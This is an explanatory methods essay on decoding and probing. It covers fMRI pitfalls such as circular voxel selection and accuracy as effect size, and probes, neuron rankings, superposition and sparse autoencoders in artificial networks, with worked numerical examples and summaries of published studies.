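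Estimates can differ in precision even with equal numbers of trials. If people often press a button just after seeing a house, the slow blood responses to the house and the button press overlap. The regression model then separates them poorly, so its estimates of the response to houses vary more. Hebart and Baker regard this as a flaw in the experimental design rather than in the estimation method.

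Shuffling the labels won't reveal the problem. It puts both precise and imprecise patterns in each condition, so accuracy falls to about 50 percent and the original result looks significant. A better check is to run the whole analysis on simulated noise with the same design, since accuracy above chance there cannot come from the brain.

### Choosing voxels with the test data

A decoder can also score above chance on pure noise if the researcher uses the same data to choose the voxels and test the decoder. This mistake is called circular selection. Suppose a brain image has 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and the researcher records 40 face trials and 40 house trials. Using all 80 trials, the researcher picks the 100 voxels with the largest differences between faces and houses. By chance alone, the average responses to faces and houses in these voxels differ by about 0.65 standard deviations on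 average.

The researcher then runs an ordinary cross-validation on those 100 voxels. But the researcher chose the voxels using the test trials as well as the training trials, so both sets tend to show the same accidental differences. The decoder will be right more than 99 percent of the time, although its true accuracy on a new recording is 50 percent. A map of the 100 voxels would also look convincing but be meaningless.

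The remedy is to select voxels without using the test data. In cross-validation, the researcher reselects the voxels in each round using only the training runs. The researcher can also define the region in advance from anatomy or a localiser scan. For example, *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* used the first session to locate face-selective regions, then tested whether those regions distinguished individual faces.

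Shuffling the labels exposes circular selection only if the researcher shuffles them before choosing the voxels. The shuffled analyses then also reach about 99 percent accuracy, so the original result does not stand out. If the researcher chooses the voxels using the real labels and shuffles only afterward, the shuffled accuracies are about 50 percent, and the false result looks highly significant.

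A milder version of the mistake occurs when researchers search the brain for the best location and then report its accuracy. If 1,000 independent searchlights contain no information, the best of them will typically classify about 68 percent of 80 trials correctly. Correcting for multiple tests can show whether a peak that high is surprising, but the peak accuracy is still likely to be too high, as is the size of an effect that has passed a threshold, so a fair estimate requires new data.

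### Does a higher accuracy mean a larger effect?

Hebart and Baker warn against treating decoding accuracy as a standardised measure of effect size, because it depends heavily on choices in the analysis, such as how many trials the researcher averages to make each pattern. Accuracy of 80 percent in one region and 60 percent in another therefore may not mean that the first region represents the stimulus more strongly.

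Suppose a region separates faces from houses by half a standard deviation on a single trial, so that D is 0.5, and the researcher records 640 trials. Averaging four trials halves the noise and doubles D. The table assumes a decoder with ideal weights:

| Trials averaged in each pattern | Accuracy | Patterns to classify | Standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 640 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 69% | 160 | 4.8 |
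| 16 | 84% | 40 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 98% | 10 | 3.0 |

The brain's response is the same in every row. Accuracy rises from 60 to 98 percent, but the evidence that it exceeds chance gets weaker because there are fewer patterns to classify.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the region. If every voxel differs between conditions by 0.1 standard deviations, with independent noise, an ideal decoder is right 69 percent of the time with 100 voxels and 84 percent with 400. Ranking regions by accuracy would put the larger one first even though its voxels are no more selective. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, two regions with very different effects may also both score close to the maximum.

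Shared noise can also distort a ranking. A searchlight that contains only unit 1 from the earlier example has an accuracy of 69 percent, while one that also contains unit 2 reaches 87 percent. The peak of the map therefore moves towards a unit with no information. High accuracy does show that there is information somewhere in the neighbourhood, which is why Haufe and colleagues consider searchlight accuracies more interpretable than weights, but the most accurate neighbourhood may not contain the most informative voxels.

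Researchers also compare accuracies when they train a decoder in one situation and test it in another, for example on photographs and then on drawings. A change in noise alone can lower accuracy, though researchers may take the fall as a sign that the brain represents the two differently. Suppose the average responses of units 1 and 2 are the same for photographs and drawings, but their noise has a correlation of 0.9 for photographs and −0.9 for drawings. A decoder trained on photographs would be right 87 percent of the time on new photographs but only 61 percent on drawings, because subtracting unit 2 now adds noise. A decoder trained on drawings would reach 87 percent on drawings.

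Hebart and Baker conclude that accuracy is at best a relative measure, suitable for comparable conditions within one study or for studies that use the same analysis. They also argue that an accuracy close to chance can be informative if it generalises across people. As an alternative they recommend measures such as the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance,

d² = δ̂₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ̂₂,

where δ̂₁ and δ̂₂ are estimates of the difference between conditions from separate parts of the data. If there is no true difference, the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and d² averages zero, even when one condition is more variable than the other. It also has no upper limit. A larger region can still have a larger distance, however, so researchers who want to rank regions should match the number of voxels and compare how noisy they are.

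### When a decoder finds nothing

In the earlier monkey study, *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015), a decoder using fMRI patterns could identify the angle of a face but not whose face it was, although single neurons signalled both. The study compared the two methods in the face patches, a set of areas in the macaque brain that process faces. According to Discover, the stimuli were photographs of five men, each from five angles. The decoder could identify the angle in every patch, but not the person, even in the anterior patches, where neurons represented identity very strongly.

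The contrast was most striking in a patch called AL, where neurons carry information about both angle and identity. A researcher with only the fMRI result might have concluded that AL represents the angle of a face but not whose face it is. The researcher would also have missed how the patches differ. *Representational geometry*, a review of earlier recordings, reports that identity signals depend on the angle of the face in the middle patches, less so in AL, and hardly at all in AM, the most anterior patch.

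Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to lie close together, while those that prefer the same identity are more scattered. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* notes that a typical voxel in primary visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, so a decoder depends on slight imbalances among them.

A rough calculation shows how much clustering matters. Suppose each of a voxel's 40,000 neurons prefers one of two faces at random. One preference will typically outnumber the other by about √40,000, or 200 neurons, which is 0.5 percent of the voxel. If the neurons instead form 40 clusters of 1,000, each with a shared preference, the typical imbalance is about √40 clusters, or 6,300 neurons. That is 16 percent of the voxel, roughly 32 times as much. If an ideal decoder is right 84 percent of the time with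 clustered neurons, it would be right only about 51 percent of the time with scattered ones, assuming the same noise. Electrodes would detect the information equally easily in both cases, because the individual neurons are equally selective.

A decoder's failure is stronger evidence that a region lacks information when the decoder was more likely to detect that information if it were there. Suppose a researcher initially gives a region a 50 percent chance of representing identity, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 percent. If the test would detect a real identity signal 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the region represents identity to about 10 percent. If the test would detect one only 10 percent of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 49 percent.

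Successfully decoding one variable is only weak evidence that the decoder could detect another in the same scans. In the macaque study, decoding angle showed that the scanner and the decoder worked, but not that they could detect a less clustered signal. A better test of sensitivity would add a simulated identity signal of realistic size and arrangement to the recordings and measure how often the decoder finds it.

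The macaque result also does not rule out decoding identity from fMRI. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports doing so in people, using two famous faces. *The neural representation of personally familiar and unfamiliar faces* tested four familiar and four unfamiliar identities, and found identity information in a wider network than earlier studies had. It attributes the difference mostly to its larger sample, which suggests that some regions where earlier studies found nothing contained identity information that those studies were too small to detect.

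## Do single-unit tests and probes disagree in artificial networks?

Single-unit tests and probes also disagree in artificial networks, mostly about how many units it takes to represent something. They disagree even though researchers can read every unit exactly and the same input gives the same activations each time. In fMRI, by contrast, a decoder can miss a signal because each voxel mixes thousands of neurons.

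Activations vary between inputs of the same kind, since one photograph of a face differs from another, and this variation takes the place of noise in the earlier formulas. But a researcher can run every labelled photograph through the network, and there are often many thousands.

With this much data, almost every unit can become significant, as almost every voxel did in the people who repeated a task 500 times. Significance is then a poor guide to which units matter. Researchers instead select units by how strongly they respond, how well they match a labelled concept, or how much weight a probe gives them, but each of these measures also needs a cut-off. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a unit.

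### Rotating the axes

A layer's activations for one input form a point in a space with one axis per unit. Someone who tests units singly looks at this space only along those axes. Suppose unit 1 responds more to faces than to houses by two standard deviations, and unit 2 responds equally to both. Their variation is independent and equally large. Rotating the space by 45 degrees replaces the two units with

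y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2
y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

| | Difference in unit 1 | Difference in unit 2 | Accuracy of unit 1 alone | Accuracy of unit 2 alone | Accuracy of a probe on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 2 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Rotated by 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 76% | 76% | 84% |

The rotation has replaced one selective unit with two weaker ones, but the probe is exactly as accurate as before once its weights change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), because (y₁ + y₂)/√2 equals x₁. For any rotation Q, the score wᵀx equals (Qw)ᵀ(Qx), so every linear probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated ones that makes the same predictions. Adding an L2 penalty doesn't change this, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights, but adding an L1 penalty does, because the sum of the absolute weights rises here from 1 to 1.41.

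The effect grows with the number of units. A rotation can spread the same difference of two standard deviations evenly over 100 units, so that each unit differs by 0.2 standard deviations. This is the earlier example of a hundred weak units, where 40 trials per condition gave a blank or nearly blank map. Before the rotation, unit 1 would have an expected t of 8.9 with the same number of trials.

Rotating a layer's activations leaves every output unchanged if the next layer's weights undo the rotation, so the network's behaviour does not show which axes are right. A better reason to trust the original axes is that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls such axes a "privileged basis".

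Suppose the function sets negative values to zero, turning (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the input first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating before the function therefore changes what the network computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, this argument applies to the neurons inside each layer's feed-forward block but not to the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason, apart from quirks of training, to expect features to line up with single dimensions of the residual stream.

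### Concept detectors in image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether image-recognition networks of that period favour their original axes. A unit in these networks is a filter, which the network applies at every position in a picture to produce a map of activations.

For each filter, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5 percent of positions across all the pictures, and marked the positions above that level. They then compared the marked area with the labelled area for each of 1,197 concepts, such as cats, legs and the colour black, using a score called intersection over union:

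IoU = area in both / area in either.

They called a filter a detector for a concept if this score exceeded 0.04.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts detected by individual filters fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Bau and colleagues point out that the rotated layer can discriminate between pictures exactly as well as the original. A researcher who counted single-filter detectors would conclude that the layer had lost most of its concepts, while an unregularised linear probe would perform exactly as before.

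The result also contradicts an earlier claim that individual units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that the units are significantly more interpretable than expected for an arbitrary set of axes.

The number of detectors depends heavily on the two cut-offs. An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts. A filter that marks an area as large as the concept itself can pass with fewer than 8 percent of its marked positions on the concept. If the concept covers 0.5 percent of the pictures, that is still about 15 times what random marking would achieve. Such a filter responds to the concept, but most of its strongest responses are to something else.

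The same cut-offs can be impossible to meet for large concepts. Suppose a colour covers 20 percent of all pixels. A filter that marks 0.5 percent of positions fails the test even if all of them are that colour, because its IoU is only 0.5/20, or 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks but not the absolute counts.

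In the last layer, human raters judged 71 percent of the automatic labels to be good descriptions, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. These figures cover the 194 of 256 filters for which raters had settled on an interpretation. In the first layer, the automatic labels scored only 37 percent, compared with 82 percent for human labels, because the labelled pictures had too few simple colours and textures to match.

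### Combining filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same kind of pictures to compare single filters with learned combinations of filters. They noted that a layer has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts, so a network would have to represent at least some concepts with several filters.

They kept the 0.5 percent cut-off and learned a weight for each filter's marked area, so that the weighted sum predicted where in a picture the concept was. They chose the best single filter on training pictures and compared it with the weighted combination on new pictures. In a second test, they averaged each filter's activation over the whole picture and predicted only whether the concept was present.

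| Layer of AlexNet | Concepts located as well or better with a combination | Concepts detected as well or better with a combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of filters did worse than single filters mainly for concepts with few labelled examples. Of the 133 concepts in the last layer that a single filter detected better, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. Exact activations do not help much when a probe has to estimate hundreds of weights from 20 pictures.

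The locating test probably exaggerates how distributed the concepts are. A single filter can mark only about 0.5 percent of positions, while 16 filters can together mark up to 8 percent, so a combination can score higher just by covering more of a large concept. This may partly explain why performance for colours kept improving up to 128 filters, while performance for materials and object parts peaked at eight. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single filter often scored zero on a picture because none of its activations there passed the cut-off.

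The detection test has no such cut-off, and combinations of filters still outperformed single filters for nearly nine-tenths of concepts. Accuracy levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. The comparison is slightly unfair to single filters here too, because Fong and Vedaldi picked the filter with the largest weight in the full probe, which may not be the most informative one. But that choice alone is unlikely to explain an advantage across so many concepts.

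The two views partly agreed. In the last layer, a filter's own score correlated significantly with its positive weight in the combination for about 82 percent of concepts, although with 256 filters a correlation of only 0.16 is enough to reach the study's threshold of p < 0.01. In the first layer, about 15 percent of filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the locating test, so a label such as "cat detector" can be correct and still leave out most of what a filter responds to.

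### More features than units

A feature here is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as being in French. A network with more features to represent than units can represent them with overlapping combinations of units, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features, and each feature produces one pattern when it occurs alone:

A: (1, 0)
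B: (−0.5, 0.87)
C: (−0.5, −0.87).

The probe for each feature can use that feature's own pattern as its weights. It then scores 1 when its feature occurs alone and −0.5 when one of the others does, so all three probes work. When A and B occur together, their patterns add and the scores of both their probes fall to 0.5. When all three features occur together, their patterns cancel and the layer's activity is the same as when none is present. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

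Neither unit responds to only one feature. Unit 1, for example, rises for A and falls for B and C. Rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own unit, because there are three features and only two axes. In the earlier example of a hundred weak units, some rotation would recover a single selective unit, but with superposition there may be no set of axes on which single-unit tests detect every feature.

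*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks with more features than units. Some neurons responded to one feature and others in the same layer responded to several unrelated ones, as happens in real networks. According to the paper, superposition itself should carry over to full-sized models, but it is much less certain that the exact geometry of the patterns will. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses.

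### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

Much of the early work on language models tried to use probes to map which neurons carry information. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained linear probes to predict words' grammatical and semantic labels from the activations of a translation network and a language model, both of which predate the general use of transformers. They combined L1 and L2 penalties to concentrate the probe's weights on a few neurons while still keeping more than one from a correlated group, and ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights.

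To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10 percent of neurons. In one version they silenced the rest and left the probe's weights as they were, and in the other they trained a new probe on the neurons that remained. The table shows accuracy for parts of speech in English:

| Neurons available to the probe | Translation, old weights | Translation, new probe | Language model, old weights | Language model, new probe |
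|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | | 92.9% | |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |

The roughly 200 lowest-ranked neurons in the translation network give 16 percent accuracy with the original probe's weights and 81 percent with a new probe. The original probe therefore hardly relied on these neurons, even though they contain a good deal of information. A map of the largest weights would not have shown them.

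Some of that information may be about the word's identity rather than its grammar. Looking up each word's most common part of speech, without using the network, gives 91.6 percent accuracy, which is higher than even the top neurons achieve. The evidence for information beyond word identity is a little stronger for semantic labels in the translation network, where the lookup scores 84.2 percent, a new probe on the top 10 percent of neurons scores 85.6, and a probe on all neurons scores 90.1.

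Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-weighted neurons were needed to reach a quarter of the total weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons, while the names of months needed only a couple. Nine of the ten words that most activated one month neuron were months, and the other was "presidential". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found a similar range in transformers, with verbs spread over many neurons and interjections concentrated in fewer. These counts are at best a rough guide to where the information is, because they depend on the penalties and because a neuron can get a large weight just by canceling variation in another.

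Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified another problem with this work. Researchers usually tested a ranking of neurons with the same probe that had produced it, so a good or bad result could reflect the quality of the probe rather than the ranking.

To separate the two, they combined two kinds of probe with several rankings of neurons. One probe was linear, as in Dalvi and colleagues' work, and the other assumed that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution. Each probe supplied one ranking, and a third ranking, made without a probe, ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between, say, past and present tense. This difference is the univariate contrast. They also used the reverse of each of these three rankings, and a random ranking.

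They tested these combinations on 156 cases, covering nine languages, various grammatical properties and three layers of a multilingual version of the language model BERT. In almost half the cases, every ranking beat random order and random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In most of the rest, one probe did better with randomly chosen or even the lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top neurons. When it could use only a few neurons, the linear probe was also more accurate with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

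Memorisation explains part of this. Antverg and Belinkov also trained both probes to predict labels assigned to words at random. The probe that assumed normal distributions did relatively well on this task, so some of its accuracy on grammar probably came from memorising words.

The three rankings agreed to some extent. Each layer has 768 neurons, so three random lists of 100 would share fewer than two on average, and the rankings' top-100 lists shared more than that in every case. The contrast ranking was the most consistent across languages. For singular and plural, its top-100 lists for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. The contrast ranking was usually a little worse than the others for probing, but altering its neurons had more effect on the model's output.

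### Limiting the number of units

A probe that can use only k neurons sits between a single-unit test and an ordinary probe. With k = 1 it finds the best single neuron, and raising k shows how much the others add. Suppose a layer separates two kinds of text by two standard deviations in total, and that this separation lies in one neuron, in ten equal ones or in a hundred. With independent variation and ideal weights, accuracy would be:

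| Neurons allowed | Signal in 1 neuron | Signal in 10 neurons | Signal in 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 62% | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 76% | 59% |
| 10 | 84% | 84% | 62% |
| 50 | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A probe on the whole layer would be right 84 percent of the time in all three cases. The curve distinguishes them, but it doesn't show redundancy. If 50 neurons carry identical copies of the signal, one neuron is enough, and the curve is flat from the start.

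Finding the best k neurons is difficult because the number of possible sets grows quickly with k. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two kinds of text, then searched among them, using an exact method for small k and step-by-step elimination for larger k. The first step is a univariate contrast, so it could discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

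"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons each responded to a large number of unrelated phrases, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" by a combination of these neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained their own neuron, others split into narrower features, and many did not change.

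If the labelled examples for a single-neuron probe compare politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined precision, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would have perfect precision as a detector of French but would miss every other French word. Even with these checks, they think current methods cannot prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

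Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, worked in the opposite direction, from the sentence to the activations. They compared pairs of short sentences such as "He smiles" and "He smiled", and predicted how far apart the two patterns would be from the properties in which the sentences differ:

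distance² ≈ w₁ × (1 if the tense differs) + w₂ × (1 if the type of subject differs) + …

A large weight means that the pattern changes a lot when the property changes. They fitted this model to whole layers of BERT and to each of the 768 units in a layer separately.

The whole layer fitted better than a typical unit. From the fourth layer on, the typical unit fitted worse, but a growing number of exceptional units came close to the whole layer. Jalouzot and colleagues ranked the units by how well each fitted alone and added them one at a time. Depending on the layer, the fit was best with between 10 and 100 of the 768 units, and it was better than with any single unit.

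The remaining units may still carry information about the sentences, even though the fit is poorer beyond that point. The distance gives every unit equal weight, so units that vary for other reasons obscure the pattern. A decoder could reduce the weights of those units to almost nothing.

Ordinary probes decoded the four most important properties, including tense, almost perfectly from every layer of BERT. The single-unit analysis, by contrast, found a group of units specialised for tense in layer 5, but from layer 6 on the only specialised group was for distinguishing questions from statements. Both results can be right if information about tense remains in the later layers but is no longer aligned with individual units.

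### Looking for better units

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers can try to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Only a few latents are active for any input. In the example with two units and three features, the autoencoder might learn three latents, one for each feature. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

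In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents make better inputs for a probe than the original activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and two language models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, both larger than any Pythia model in the earlier study. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the full activations.

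They measured performance by the probability that a probe scores a positive example higher than a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They then tested whether adding latents as an option would help someone who picks the best method on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples, that person would choose latents in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on Gemma would be slightly worse than without them.

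This is unsurprising when data are plentiful, because an autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack. Latents could still help when data are scarce or unreliable, by giving a probe a few meaningful inputs instead of thousands of arbitrary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested probes with as few as two training examples, with one class much rarer than the other, and with up to half of the labels flipped. On average, the latents gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Probes trained on latents often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

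One of these failures occurred on the task of detecting the phrase "living room". The eight latents with the largest differences between the classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments, which was presumably selected by chance. Using only the living-room latent raised the probe's score on the altered texts by 0.024. Selecting units by a contrast can therefore bring in irrelevant ones, even when each unit has a clear label.

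A researcher might accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a probe made of readable parts, so equal or worse accuracy doesn't show that the latents are poor units for locating information. But Kantamneni and colleagues matched several of the supposed benefits for interpretation, such as finding mislabelled data, with simple methods that used no autoencoder. Their probes also worked better with 128 latents than with 16, which suggests that one latent seldom captures a whole concept.

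The latents also depend on how the autoencoder is built. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that a larger autoencoder may learn narrower combinations of concepts instead of simply adding those that a smaller one missed. A feature that occupies one latent in a small autoencoder could then occupy several in a large one for the same language model. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate latents and latents that change when training starts from different random numbers. The number of latents found to represent something therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

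*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes stricter comparisons than earlier work. It compares probes on 20 selected latents with probes on the full activation, on 20 randomly chosen active latents, and on the single direction in which the activations vary most. It repeats the tests with autoencoders trained from five random starting points. If the random latents predict a text's topic or sentiment nearly as well as the selected ones, the accuracy of the selected latents is little evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

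## Does the system use the information where an analysis finds it?

Suppose a small network has two units. Unit 1 signals whether a picture shows a face and unit 2 signals whether it is bright, but the network's output depends only on unit 1. A significance test and a probe would both detect brightness in unit 2, but silencing that unit would not change the output. Any neuron, latent or voxel that helps a decoder could likewise carry information that the rest of the system does not use.

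### From decodable to represented

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue in *Decoding the Brain* that neuroscientists often overlook that the brain may not use the information a decoder finds. They reject what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if a decoder can extract information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They take a pattern to represent information when it carries that information and plays a role in the brain because of it.

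They trace the dictum to the idea that if a pattern represents something, later stages of the brain must be able to read it, so a decoder should be able to as well. Many models assume that the later stages do this with a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, as a linear decoder does. On this reasoning, a linear decoder's success shows that the information is in a form the brain could use, which is good evidence that the brain represents it.

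In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities is enough to read it out. Misaki and colleagues describe such information as directly available, because a single unit that receives the pattern could read it in one step.

This view explains what later visual areas contribute, which information alone cannot. The retina's signals contain all the information about an object's identity that the visual system can use, but a simple weighted sum cannot extract it. Later areas cannot add information about the object, so they must change its format, making identity linearly readable. A linear decoder can detect that change, but a sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder might miss it because it could already identify the object from the retina's signals.

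Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are less conservative than this suggests. They call these decoders "informationally greedy" because they exploit almost any difference between conditions, including ones the brain does not use. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, whose neurons respond to the orientation of edges. In humans, neurons with similar preferences lie together in columns on a scale of about 2 millimetres, which is too fine for typical voxels to separate. Decoders can nevertheless predict orientation from V1 voxels, and researchers disagree about why. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons for some orientations, the preferred orientation may vary across the map of the visual field, or the decoder may detect responses to the edges of the stimulus. The decoder may therefore succeed for a reason unrelated to how V1 represents orientation.

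Motion can be decoded more accurately from an area where a smaller share of neurons is sensitive to it. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ signal the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5/MT+. Later work found that fMRI responses were biased towards some directions of motion in V1 and neighbouring areas but not in V5/MT+, which could explain the difference in accuracy.

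The two sides are partly talking about different data. No neuron receives voxels as input, so successfully decoding fMRI patterns shows little about what a neuron could read. The argument from linear readability is stronger for recordings of single neurons, although a later neuron still has to be connected to the right ones. It is strongest for a layered artificial network in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. A unit in the next layer could then compute exactly the same weighted sum as a linear probe, but the probe's success doesn't show that any unit does.

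A decoder can also succeed without matching the format of the code. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decodes binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. Each decimal number corresponds to one binary number (6 is 110), so a model built on decimal features can succeed even though the simulated code contains no decimal digits.

### Can better decoding or behaviour rescue the inference?

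One of the three replies Ritchie and colleagues consider is that no careful scientist accepts the dictum. They answer with examples from 2005 to 2014, several by researchers who helped develop decoding. The examples include a 2011 study that used decoding to examine what frontal and parietal regions represent.

Another reply is to limit the dictum to the regions where decoding works best. The motion results count against this, since they would favor V1 over V5/MT+. The limit would also suggest that a region with poor decoding does not represent the information. That can be wrong, since decoding in the monkey face patches missed identity signals that single neurons carried.

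The third reply links decoding to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged shapes. The shape's category could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a region further along the visual pathway. Decoding from the lateral occipital complex succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they didn't, whereas decoding from the early areas did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This suggests that people's judgements may rely on information in the lateral occipital complex and not on information in the early areas.

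Ritchie and colleagues accept a correlation between a region's signal and behavior as useful evidence, but not as enough to establish what the region represents. A region can carry information that correlates with the information used in a decision without contributing to the decision. Suppose region A's signal influences reaction time, and region B receives a copy of that signal plus independent noise of equal variance. If the strength of A's signal correlates with reaction time at −0.40, the strength of B's will correlate at about −0.28, even if the brain never uses B's copy.

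Ritchie and colleagues recommend testing a psychological model of how people use the information. For example, if a decoder separates animals from objects, pictures whose patterns lie far from its boundary should be easier to classify, so people should respond to them faster. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this relationship in brain recordings. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone because it tests whether the arrangement of the patterns predicts behavior. But region B could pass this test too, and Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that such results settle whether the brain uses the information.

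### Useful, usable and used

Some of this dispute is about what "representation" means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, later stages could read its format, and later stages actually use the information.

Information can be easy to decode without being useful. For example, the neural activity of a rat in a maze may reflect the texture of the walls in an easily readable form, even though texture doesn't help the rat find food. If the rat starts looking for a wall to climb, the same activity becomes useful without changing. The retina's signals about object identity are useful, but they need further processing before a simple decoder can read them. Information that is both useful and readable can still have no effect on behaviour.

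Baker and colleagues sort researchers' uses of "representation" into three levels: any state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or usable, and a state the system actually uses. They place linear decoding at the second level because it assumes both a relevant task and a readable format. On their account, Kriegeskorte and Kievit's definition is legitimate for studying what information a brain area makes available, and becomes a mistake only when someone takes it as proof that the system uses that information, an inference Ritchie and colleagues reject.

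At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representation and which they relied on in publications. Some thought in terms of actual use but published evidence only of usability. None relied on a higher level in publications than the one they had in mind. The poll was informal and small, but it is consistent with the complaint that readers and authors may take a decoding result to mean more than it shows.

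### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy can also mislead about what information is present, apart from whether the system uses it. As with Dalvi and colleagues' probes, some of the accuracy may come from recognising words rather than grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that simply learns to label "walk" as a verb.

Antverg and Belinkov's test with random labels was a control task, a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always be an adjective and "green" always a verb. A second probe of the same design then learns these invented labels. Since they have no connection to grammar, Hewitt and Liang reason that any success must come from the probe's own ability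 to learn the list. The measure of interest is

margin = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the margin by which its accuracy on real labels exceeds its accuracy on random ones. This is unrelated to how selectively a unit responds. If a probe scores 95 percent on real parts of speech and 90 percent on random ones, the margin is only 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had larger margins than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech. The neural networks were more accurate at predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other, and changes to their design could increase their margins with a small loss of accuracy.

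A control task with random labels is an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must always have the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it is not much like language.

The margin can also penalise a probe for using information that is in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that margin, it looked like the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. If the activations identify each word, they already contain what a probe needs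 to look up that word's random label.

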